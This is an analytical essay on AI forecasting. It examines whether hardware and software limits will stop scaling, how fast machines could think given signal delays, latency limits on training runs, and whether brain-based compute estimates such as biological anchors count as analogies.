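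Some past gains may also have depended on better hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times more at 10²⁵. Developers would lose such gains if they stopped getting more computation, so a trend from years of rapid growth in computation would overstate what software can do alone. Davidson expects the effect to be small if AI companies measure progress every few months, as he guesses they do, because the size of their training runs changes little in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would settle this. The dependence on scale could also help explain why Patel and Han, who used small training runs, found slower progress.

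Future progress could be faster than these rates if AI takes over more of the research. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

### Why Dettmers expects scaling to stop

Dettmers starts from the rule that "linear progress needs exponential resources." Each further improvement of the same size takes several times the resources of the one before. The scaling law from DeepMind has a similar shape, since halving the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss takes about 90 times as much computation. But this rule doesn't imply that progress will stop, because resources can grow exponentially too. Dettmers agrees that they used to. He argues that developers could get steady progress for a roughly steady cost while GPUs kept improving,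 but that this period is over.

The physical part of Dettmers's case is that moving data has not kept pace with arithmetic, which he attributes to distance. A processor keeps a little memory next to its arithmetic circuits and larger memories further away. The larger ones are slower, even though they use the same technology, because the data has further to travel. Dettmers says that a chip capable of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be easy to make, but that nobody could supply it with data fast enough to use it.

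The rest of his case is about the history of GPUs. He thinks their performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once. These include special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expected better ways of connecting chips in a data centre to bring further gains only until 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years", after which further improvement would be "physically infeasible".

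The limit he describes is mostly financial. If chips stopped improving, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 billion after two tenfold increases in computation. Few companies could afford that, but it would be physically possible. By Forethought's figures, AI could use a hundred times as much power as it did in early 2025 and still use no more than about 30% of the world's electricity.

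Dettmers applies the same rule to ideas. He argues that new ideas in an established field are so closely related to old ones that they bring only small refinements. That often happens, but matrix multiplication is an exception. After years of very small improvements, OpenAI's proof lowered the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 in one step.

He also weakens his conclusion when he discusses smaller companies. He writes that Moonshot and Z.ai have reached the frontier with comparatively few resources, and that better research could turn the large AI companies' hardware into a liability. If so, AI could keep improving after scaling ends.

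Dettmers doesn't claim that AI is useless. A month after the essay, he wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95% of its text, mostly from his spoken notes. But he says that AGI must also be able to do physical work, and he thinks the data needed to train robots for this is too expensive to collect. The claim in his essay's title, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, therefore depends partly on a claim about the cost of data.

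### The same conclusion from a different premise

Dettmers had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in about 2020, when he wrote on the forum LessWrong, as tim_dettmers, that AGI "will be physically impossible with classical computers". He pointed out that no structure can be smaller than an atom, that a surface can shed only so much heat, and that signals can't travel faster than light. He expected computers to reach these limits "within a couple of years" and fall far short of the brain. He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic. He saw quantum computing as the only way to get further, and thought it might become powerful enough between 2035 and 2037.

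That argument needed an estimate of the brain's computing power, which Dettmers had put at about 10²¹ FLOP/s in a 2015 blog post. This is a million times Carlsmith's central figure. A reader in the discussion *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* objected that computers could already do 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and asked whether Dettmers was really saying that nobody would make them a thousand times faster, perhaps ever.

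At today's 10¹³ FLOP per joule, Dettmers's own estimate of the brain, 10²¹ FLOP/s, takes 100 megawatts, which a large data centre can supply. A shortage of raw arithmetic therefore no longer supports his conclusion. This only partly answers Dettmers, who also argued that computers can't pack their parts as densely as a brain does and that large networks of chips waste much of their power on communication.

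The 2025 essay gives no figure for how much the brain computes. Its conclusion depends on the claim that GPUs have stopped improving, so the reader's 2021 objection to the thousandfold gap does not apply to it.

### How much capacity do developers leave unused?

According to Together AI, Dan Fu's reply to Dettmers, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, estimated that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4, often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do. When companies run finished models for their customers, the figure is often below 10%.

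Nobody can use more than 100% of a chip, so training could become at most five times more efficient this way. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic might double that, which would account for the tenfold gain Fu expects. Under DeepMind's scaling law, ten times as much computation closes about 30% of the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss the law allows. If Dettmers is right about everything else, the gains Fu expects would delay the end of scaling but not prevent it.

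It is also unclear how much of the unused 80% anyone can recover. Chips often sit idle because they are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. Dettmers and Fu debated this in January in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers stressed the burden of moving data, while Fu stressed the performance that developers fail to use. Both can be right, since better software might reduce the time a chip spends waiting for data.

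Fu also argued that developers had trained the models of 2025 on older hardware, so a disappointing year was weak evidence of what the newest chips could do. Clusters of more than 100,000 of these chips had yet to show their effect. An advantage of this reply is that later results could test it.

### Loss starts falling faster

Progress sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. The analysis, done for METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI, fits one straight line to the models before February 2026 and another to those after it. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year along the first line and 0.156 along the second, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76, the loss at which a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics,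 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

A fixed scaling law with steady growth in computation would not produce this. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the gap between loss and its floor shrinks by the same fraction each year, so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. OpenAI must have increased its training computation unusually fast, or found ways to get more from each FLOP, or both. We can't tell which from its chart, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

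*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use computing power it hadn't been able to use well. If so, the jump comes partly from a backlog, and the steep line shouldn't be extended very far. If the new rate held until November, loss has fallen by an average of about 0.06 per year since early 2024, which is still more than twice the old rate.

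Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

The first year after Dettmers's essay therefore counts against his forecast of a slowdown. Pretraining improved faster that year, as Fu's point about timing would suggest. But Dettmers allowed for a second year, and the gains from using up a backlog can't be repeated. The data also don't test his claim about the price of computation, since they don't include what OpenAI spent.

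Figures on hardware bear more directly on that claim. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth had slowed, but there was no sign of a limit by mid-2026. However, buyers could have produced this growth by spending 2.5 times as much each year, so it doesn't show whether chips provided more computing power per dollar.

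A more directly relevant Epoch AI estimate, from November, is that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. This is hard to reconcile with the view that GPUs no longer improve in any way that matters. Dettmers could reply that this is another one-time gain, and Epoch AI does expect the pace to slow.

Forethought's estimate of 12 orders of magnitude of room for better software remains untested. A few months of rapid progress are compatible with either 3 or 15 orders of magnitude of room.

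### Loss and capability sped up at different times

Trends in loss and capability have not moved together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in its capabilities index accelerated by about 90% in April 2024. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also sped up, around the time that reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, didn't. Yet the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A forecast based only on loss would have missed most of the progress in AI during that time.

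In 2026 the reverse happened, when OpenAI's loss showed a break that two capability indices did not match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, describes a note in which METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

This matters for Dettmers, because his argument assumes that AI will stop improving much when scaling does. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested something similar on models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models built on base models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose about 52% as fast as the best scores of all such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this applied to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, AI would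 keep improving at about half speed even if pretraining made no further progress. Some of that improvement also needs computation, so it might slow further if hardware stopped improving entirely.

The loss trend can't continue at its present rate for long. From 0.76, a fall of 0.156 per year would bring loss to zero in less than five years, and a model with zero loss would predict every token with certainty. Real code contains choices that nobody could predict, so loss must level off at some floor above zero, but the points on OpenAI's chart don't yet show where. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the problems that Pachocki himself raised with using perplexity to set limits.

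## From signal delays to speed of thought

Even with unlimited energy, a computer would be limited by the time signals take to travel between its parts. Brains have the same limit, and their signals are much slower. Nick Bostrom compares the two in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while an ordinary processor's clock ticks two billion times per second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. If a signal has to reach any part of a brain and return within ten milliseconds, the brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across, whereas an electronic brain could be the size of a dwarf planet.

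From figures like these, people conclude that machines could think a million times faster than we do. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes another passage from the book, in which Bostrom imagines a simulated brain at that speed doing a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. At a mere 10,000 times human speed, it would watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (For a fall of one metre, it would be about an hour and a quarter.)

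The speeds alone don't support this conclusion, because

time per thought = sequential steps × time per step

Each sequential step depends on the result of the one before. Signal speeds determine only the time per step, so the linking premise here is a claim about how many steps a thought requires.

### How many steps in a row?

Human reaction times put a rough upper limit on how many sequential steps the brain can use for a quick task. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, pointed out that people react within a few hundred milliseconds in a wide range of tasks, which is only about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. The brain therefore has time for only about 100 sequential steps to recognise a face, for example. Feldman concluded that the brain must do a great deal in parallel, since a conventional program running at the speed of neurons would be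 far too slow.

This "100-step rule" counts neuron steps, but the amount of computation in a step depends on the hardware. A neuron may combine signals from 10,000 others in one step. A transistor circuit would need several steps in a row to add up the same signals, and nobody knows how many it would need to reproduce everything important that a neuron does.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state a number openly in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors can switch billions of times per second and fast neurons fire about 100 times per second. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one spike, they argue, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person:

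10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

Some critics objected that a neuron's work takes far more than 1,000 transistor operations. That is probably true of the total, but operations that happen at the same time don't add to the delay. A circuit that multiplies two numbers has thousands of transistors but can finish in about eight clock cycles. A thousand sequential steps therefore seems a generous allowance for passing on a spike. According to the supplement, scientists don't agree on how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron "choosing" whether to fire, but it would be surprising if that took well over a thousand sequential steps.

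The factor of 10,000 is an informed guess about neurons. It also describes a machine with separate circuits for every neuron, which nobody has built at the scale of a human brain. The neurons in today's AI models share far fewer circuits, which makes the models far slower.

### What slows down a language model

Suppose a language model has 100 layers spread across a building, and each layer must send its result through 100 metres of optical fibre to the next. Light in fibre travels at about 200 million metres per second, so each crossing takes half a microsecond. The 100 crossings take 50 microseconds per token. The model can't start on a token until it has finished the one before, so it can write at most 20,000 tokens per second.

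Real models are much slower. Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the CMOS estimate, worked out a typical speed for the chips of the time in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. An Nvidia A100's clock ticks about once per nanosecond, but the chip needs 30 ticks to fetch data from its nearest cache and at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply any two matrices at all. A multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. With 100 layers and two multiplications in a row per layer, a token takes

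200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

or 50 tokens per second. This is 400 times slower than the fibre would allow. In 2026, users of large commercial models typically get between tens and a few hundred tokens per second.

Reading the model's parameters from memory takes most of the time. An H100 can do 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*). For a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, the arithmetic for one token takes about 70 microseconds, while reading all the parameters takes 21 milliseconds, 300 times as long.

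If a company divides the model among eight chips, each reads an eighth of the parameters in 2.6 milliseconds, and other delays start to matter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow nine microseconds for a chip to start a multiplication and share the result with its neighbours, which comes to 1.8 milliseconds for 200 multiplications. The travel time of light adds almost nothing, since light crosses the metre or so between neighbouring chips in a few nanoseconds. Some manufacturers have exceeded 2,000 tokens per second by keeping the parameters in small memories right beside the arithmetic circuits.

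The speed of light could become the main obstacle in a much faster machine. In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplying circuit. The engineer estimated that this would run a model about a million times faster than a brain, though a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. A critic replied that a network with 10¹⁵ connections, a high estimate for the human brain, would need about two square kilometres of silicon. A signal takes over three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so if every step had to wait for a signal from the far side, the machine could take only about 300,000 steps per second. The engineer puts the brain at 1,000 steps per second, so the speedup would fall from a million to 300. The engineer answered that the machine would consist of many chips with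 separate clocks, grouped so that most signals travel only a short way. How much signal delays slow such a machine therefore depends on how often its program has to send signals between distant parts.

### How many tokens in a thought?

A speed in tokens per second still doesn't measure speed of thought, because how much faster a machine is than a person depends on the task. Erdil estimates that a model writing 50 tokens per second produces about 20 words per second, while a person typing quickly produces about one, which makes the model about 20 times faster by that measure. At multiplying whole numbers, computers are more than ten billion times faster than people.

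Typing speed is also a poor measure of thinking speed. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a person may reach the same answer at a glance or need a week. The table shows how much faster than a person a model would be, depending on how many tokens it needs to match a minute of human thought.

| Tokens per minute of human thought | Speedup at 50 tokens per second | Speedup at 20,000 tokens per second |
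|---|---|---|
| 150 (about what a fast typist writes) | 20 | 8,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 400 |
| 60,000 | 0.05 | 20 |

Which row is right depends on the task and the model, and the only way to find out is to give people and the model the same problems and time them. The model may not be faster. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could play as well as the best people only if they had far more time.

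Erdil prefers to compare total computation. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token, the brain has enough computing power to run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. But this comparison relies on an estimate of the brain's computation, and it measures how much work a machine does rather than how soon it finishes, which is what matters to someone waiting for an answer.

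### More copies or faster ones?

Cannell, who also thinks the brain is close to the practical limit on energy efficiency, argues that its slowness makes sense because it has only 10 or 20 watts. In his view, it gets more from that power by running an enormous memory slowly than it would by running a small one fast. He estimates that a GPU, which runs a small memory fast, does about as much arithmetic as a brain but has roughly a thousandth of the memory and a thousandth of the total memory bandwidth.

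Holding one network the size of a brain would therefore take about a thousand GPUs. Those GPUs could do a thousand brains' worth of arithmetic, so they could run about a thousand copies of the network at once, each at roughly human speed. Cannell says that a million GPUs could run a million copies, but couldn't run one copy a thousand times faster.

An H100 can run extra copies of a model in little extra time because it computes with parameters much faster than it reads them from memory. In the time it takes to read one parameter, the chip can use it about 300 times. Generating text for a single user therefore leaves nearly all its arithmetic circuits idle, and the same memory reads could serve about 300 users.

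Adding chips can still increase speed. Dividing the 70-billion-parameter model among eight chips reduced the time per token, and further division would help until the delays between chips took up most of the time. Cannell accepts that this limit depends on the chips' design, so his argument is mainly about GPUs. He expects future chips to combine memory and arithmetic as brains do, and in one of his examples such chips run minds at 100 times human speed for the same price as GPUs running them at human speed.

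Max H, the commenter who had questioned Cannell's way of measuring efficiency, thinks the brain is slow because of biological limits, not because slowness is good design. By his rough estimate, chips have about 10,000 times the brain's power density, so a chip that could run the brain's algorithms could run them much faster. Cannell's trade-off would still apply, because the extra speed would use extra energy. But an AI company can pay for more than the brain's 20 watts if a customer needs an answer quickly.

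Even at human speed, a million copies could screen a million possible drugs in the time one copy takes to screen one. They would be much less help with a long proof in which each step depends on the last.

### How delays limit training

Training also has steps that must happen in order. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the loss. The next step uses the changed parameters, so it can't start until the current step finishes. Within a step, the layers must also be computed one after another.

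Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plainer account of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work, derives a limit from this:

N ≤ (t × B) / (80 × L × d)

N is the number of parameters, t the length of the training run, B the number of tokens in a batch, L the number of layers and d the delay for each matrix multiplication. The factor of 80 assumes that developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio under DeepMind's scaling law, and that each layer needs four multiplications in a row per step. For a three-month run with four million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a delay of nine microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the latency wall, and adding chips would not let a developer exceed it.

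Efficiency would suffer much earlier. They estimate that beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, chips would spend so long moving data that much of their arithmetic capacity would go unused. In 2024 they thought developers might reach that scale in about three years.

Only d in the formula is related to the speed of light, and light accounts for little of the nine microseconds. Most of the delay comes from how current chips start a multiplication and pass on its result. The computation needed for training grows with the square of N, so cutting the delay tenfold would allow training runs a hundred times larger.

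So would batches ten times larger, if they worked. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to change the parameters, but the benefit runs out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximate formula for the progress made in one step:

progress = maximum progress / (1 + b/B)

Here b is the critical batch size. A batch of that size achieves half the maximum progress per step, and a batch ten times larger achieves 91%. The developer then processes ten times as much text per step for less than twice the progress.

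No physical law determines b, so researchers have to measure it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training computation, which roughly cancels the growth in the number of layers. If it grows with the cube root instead, as DeepSeek reported, efficiency starts to fall at 3 × 10³³ FLOP and the wall moves to 3 × 10³⁶, a run that would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this case optimistic. A measurement that appeared days before their paper gives an intermediate result, with efficiency starting to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The threshold for efficient training varies by five orders of magnitude across these three cases, even though the chips and the speed of light are the same.

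*Power Lines* (2025) later found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of training text. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off during training, with a similar pattern in models of one billion and seven billion parameters. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, the researchers trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) confirms that batches beyond the critical size save far fewer steps. But a model at the wall would have more than 50,000 times as many parameters as the larger of those two models. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also notes that the cost of experiments has severely limited research on a closely related question, which batch size gives the best final model.

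The direct approach's middle estimate for training human-level AI is 10³⁵ FLOP, which is far above the wall at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP but below the one at 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Even the lower wall wouldn't rule out human-level AI, because the estimate is of how much compute would be enough, not of the minimum required.

Other constraints may limit training before signal delays do. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars. The 400-trillion-parameter model would need about 8 quadrillion tokens, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion will be available by 2030. Developers could also train for longer than three months, and doubling the time would allow a run four times larger.

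### Waiting for the world

An AI that thought a million times faster than people would still have to wait for cells to grow and concrete to set. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, the writer Kevin Kelly objects that faster thinking can't speed up progress very much because slower processes soon hold it back.

If w is the share of a project's time that goes on such waiting, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

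1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

For a ten-year project with one year of waiting, w is 0.1. Thinking a hundred times faster shortens the project to about 13 months, and thinking a million times faster shortens it to about 12. If waiting takes up only a thousandth of the time, the same two speedups make the project about 91 and 999 times faster. An extremely fast mind therefore has a large advantage over a fast one in some fields and almost none in others.

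Kelly's objection is strongest if w stays fixed. A fast thinker could plan experiments more carefully, run many of them at once or replace some with simulations. Yudkowsky has argued that it would also look for faster tools, such as molecular machines, whose basic movements take very little time. But the first such machines would be built with ordinary laboratory equipment, and a robot arm can't move a million times faster just because its control program runs a million times faster. Nobody knows how long building them would take.

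Estimating how much waiting a project involves requires looking at the project itself, because the speed of light doesn't settle it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have studied how good AI might become, but seldom how hard it would be to develop a particular technology. The essay cites Ajeya Cotra's prediction that after "a year or two", superhuman AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light. It proposes that researchers choose one such technology, specify how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then estimate how long the work would take.

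Its only public example of such an analysis is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. Binder found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks. But a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years, unless someone found an earlier sign that the drug worked.

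## Whether these estimates are analogies

Many people turn to physics because they distrust analogies, but the numbers that link a physical limit to a capability often come from brains or past technology. Borrowing a number from the brain may itself be an analogy, depending on how the argument uses the number. If it is, these people are still relying on an analogy.

### What philosophers count as an analogy

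The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. A source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target has that feature too. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets may have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis. For AI, the source is the brain, the target is a future machine, and the further feature is an amount of computation.

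Bad arguments fit this form as well as good ones do, and nobody has found a rule that separates them. Counting similarities doesn't work, because many similarities are irrelevant. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions: the source and the target must share observable properties, those properties must be causally connected to the further feature in the source, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, considers these conditions too strict because they would exclude good analogies in mathematics. He requires a clear connection of any kind in the source, and no critical difference that would stop it from holding in the target.

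The claim that AI will need a brain's worth of computation does badly on both of Bartha's conditions. The brain does a lot of computation and can write novels, but nobody has shown that writing novels requires that much computation. Brains also differ from computers in ways that could matter. Neurons are slow and imprecise compared with transistors, and a brain has to grow from a single cell.

The encyclopedia also describes a way to make an argument from analogy conclusive. Suppose a used car's value depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that match on all six must then have the same value, so anyone who knows the value of one knows the value of the other. Stiefel and Coggan rely on a rule like this when they say a machine has to do as much computation as a brain. If the task alone determined the amount of computation, measuring one brain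 would be enough to know how much a machine needs. But a person and a computer do very different amounts of computation to multiply the same two numbers. The task and the type of computer determine only the minimum amount, which nobody can find by measuring a brain.

### Bismuth and wax

John Norton, the philosopher who objects to the usual accounting behind Landauer's limit, also has a theory of inductive inference, which is reasoning from evidence to a conclusion that the evidence doesn't guarantee. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares two such inferences. One is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does. The other is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. They have the same form, but the first is so safe that chemistry textbooks depend on it, and the second is poor. The first is better because samples of an element generally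 share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton concludes that "all induction is local", meaning that facts of this kind, and not any general rule, justify every inductive inference.

Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, applies the theory to Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. Galileo saw bright points on the dark side of the line between night and day, and compared them to peaks on Earth that catch the sun before the plains do. His argument rests on the fact that sunlight travels in straight lines in both places. The comparison with Earth makes it look like an analogy, but only serves to make the argument easier to explain.

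If Norton is right, there is no sharp line between analogies and other empirical reasoning. DeepMind's scaling law also extends a conclusion from some cases to others, and it depends on larger models following the same curve as smaller ones. "That's only an analogy" is then a weak objection. A critic has to say which fact would justify the inference and why we should doubt that fact.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal rule exists but objects that people often use an analogy before they know the local fact that would justify it. Someone who knows that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter can guess, before learning the general theorem, that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms might vibrate like tuning forks, so they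 looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of light hydrogen emits. The idea failed, but it was worth testing. *For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2022) makes a different objection, that Norton's local facts themselves involve general principles, which need their own support.

Bartha's objection fits the brain estimates well. To justify the claim that AI will need as much computation as a brain, we would need a law relating ability to computation in both brains and machines, and nobody has found one. Until someone does, the brain's figure is a reasonable first guess at what AI will need, just as comparing atoms to tuning forks once was.

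### Five kinds of premise

The premises that link computation to capability differ in what else has to be true for them to hold.

| Kind of premise | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Sorting a billion items by comparing pairs takes at least 2.85 × 10¹⁰ comparisons | The definition of the task and of the permitted steps |
| Measured on the system in question | GPT-6 Astra solves a physics problem for less than $3 | An accurate measurement, and future problems of the same sort |
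| Existence proof | A brain does a person's thinking on 20 watts | The brain really doing the task on that power |
| Extrapolated from a trend | Loss will go on following the curve fitted to smaller models | The causes of the trend continuing to operate |
| Carried over by similarity | AI will need as much computation as a brain | The two being alike in whatever determines the requirement |

Only the last kind is an analogy in the ordinary sense. A trend comes close, since it assumes a technology's future will resemble its past, but the comparison is between stages of the same technology. Real estimates often mix several kinds. Forethought's estimate of 12 orders of magnitude for better software, for example, depends on both a brain estimate and a trend.

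### Taking the brain away

One way to test an argument is to remove the source case and see whether the conclusion loses its support or only its numerical value. If it loses its support, the next step is to check whether the argument needs the new system to resemble the source. The encyclopedia's point that a general law covering both cases makes the source irrelevant suggests the first step.

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about sunlight passes the first step, because the brain supplied only one of several possible numbers. They need the brain to get their figure of 10¹⁷ virtual workers, but they also reached a very large population from the energy that an average person uses today. An estimate based on the price of GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations also implies that sunlight could power a great deal of intellectual work.

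Another argument is that 20 watts can be enough because a brain thinks on 20 watts. This argument depends entirely on the brain, since no other known system does everything a person can do on so little power. But it isn't an analogy, because it doesn't need a machine to resemble a brain. It concludes only that the laws of physics permit such a system, which they must, since one exists. The brain shows that some arrangement of matter can think on 20 watts, but it doesn't show whether silicon chips can.

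The argument that AI will need what a brain needs also fails if the brain is taken out of it, and it does require a resemblance. It assumes that the machine will be about as efficient as the brain, which is the point people disagree about.

Carlsmith's estimate falls in between. To express the brain's work in FLOP/s, he has to assume that a fairly simple model of a neuron behaves enough like a real one. This assumption compares a neuron with a model built to imitate it, and neuroscientists can test it, at least in principle. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith says that the AI systems need not resemble the brain on the inside. He also avoids asking how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to a brain. He compares this to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which makes little sense until someone says what the bricks have to do.

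The test needs some care when the number is itself the conclusion, as with Krauss's 120 years. Without an estimate of the brain's computation, he could conclude only that matching the brain's efficiency will take some time. The test also needs care when the conclusion is about people, such as the claim that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. That claim has to mention the brain, but comparing a machine with a brain is different from inferring that they are alike. The argument depends on a resemblance only if it assumes that the machine thinks in the same sequence of steps as a person.

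### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is a harder case, because it uses the brain both as an existence proof and as a guide to what AI will need. The report forecasts transformative AI, which Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* defines as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with roughly 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford it. She based the first estimate on several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

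The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a person's brain does as they grow up and learn. Cotra and Forethought both estimate it at about 10²⁴ FLOP.

The evolution anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries since neurons first appeared, about a billion years ago. Cotra assumed that around 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s:

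10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra rounded this to 10⁴¹, though Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the weight went to estimates in between, which base the size of a neural network on the brain's FLOP/s and use machine learning trends to estimate how much training it would need. According to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100.

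Physics doesn't help much in choosing between the two anchors. At today's 10¹³ FLOP per joule, the lifetime anchor takes 10¹¹ joules, which costs about $2,800 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The evolution anchor takes 10²⁸ joules, or well over a thousand years of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Less than a day of that sunlight would be enough with chips at Forethought's version of Landauer's limit.

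Each anchor starts from an existence proof, since people do learn and evolution did produce them. But Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation engineers would need, and the lifetime anchor applies to AI only if engineers' learning methods are about as good as a child's, including everything the child inherits. Training GPT-4 took about twenty lifetimes' worth of computation by this measure, and the model still fell far short of a human expert. AI developers' methods in 2023 were therefore less efficient than the brain's, and Cotra's low weight for this anchor was sensible.

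The evolution anchor assumes less. It requires engineers to use computation at least as well as evolution did, which seems likely, since evolution could not plan ahead or study its own results. However, the estimate counts only the computation done by the animals' nervous systems. A simulation would also have to include the animals' environment, and nobody knows in how much detail.

### Can the brain's figure set a date?

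Yudkowsky attacked this way of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue from 2021. It begins in 1988 with Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. He predicted human-level AI for around the same time. Moravec was nearly right about supercomputers, which reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

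Yudkowsky explains the failure by splitting the forecast into three parts: how much computing power people will have, how fast their understanding of intelligence will improve, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of understanding. Moravec could read the first off a graph, but Yudkowsky says of the third that "we know almost nothing". Yudkowsky argues that human-level AI must be possible because human brains exist, but he rejects using the brain's estimated computing power to predict when it will arrive.

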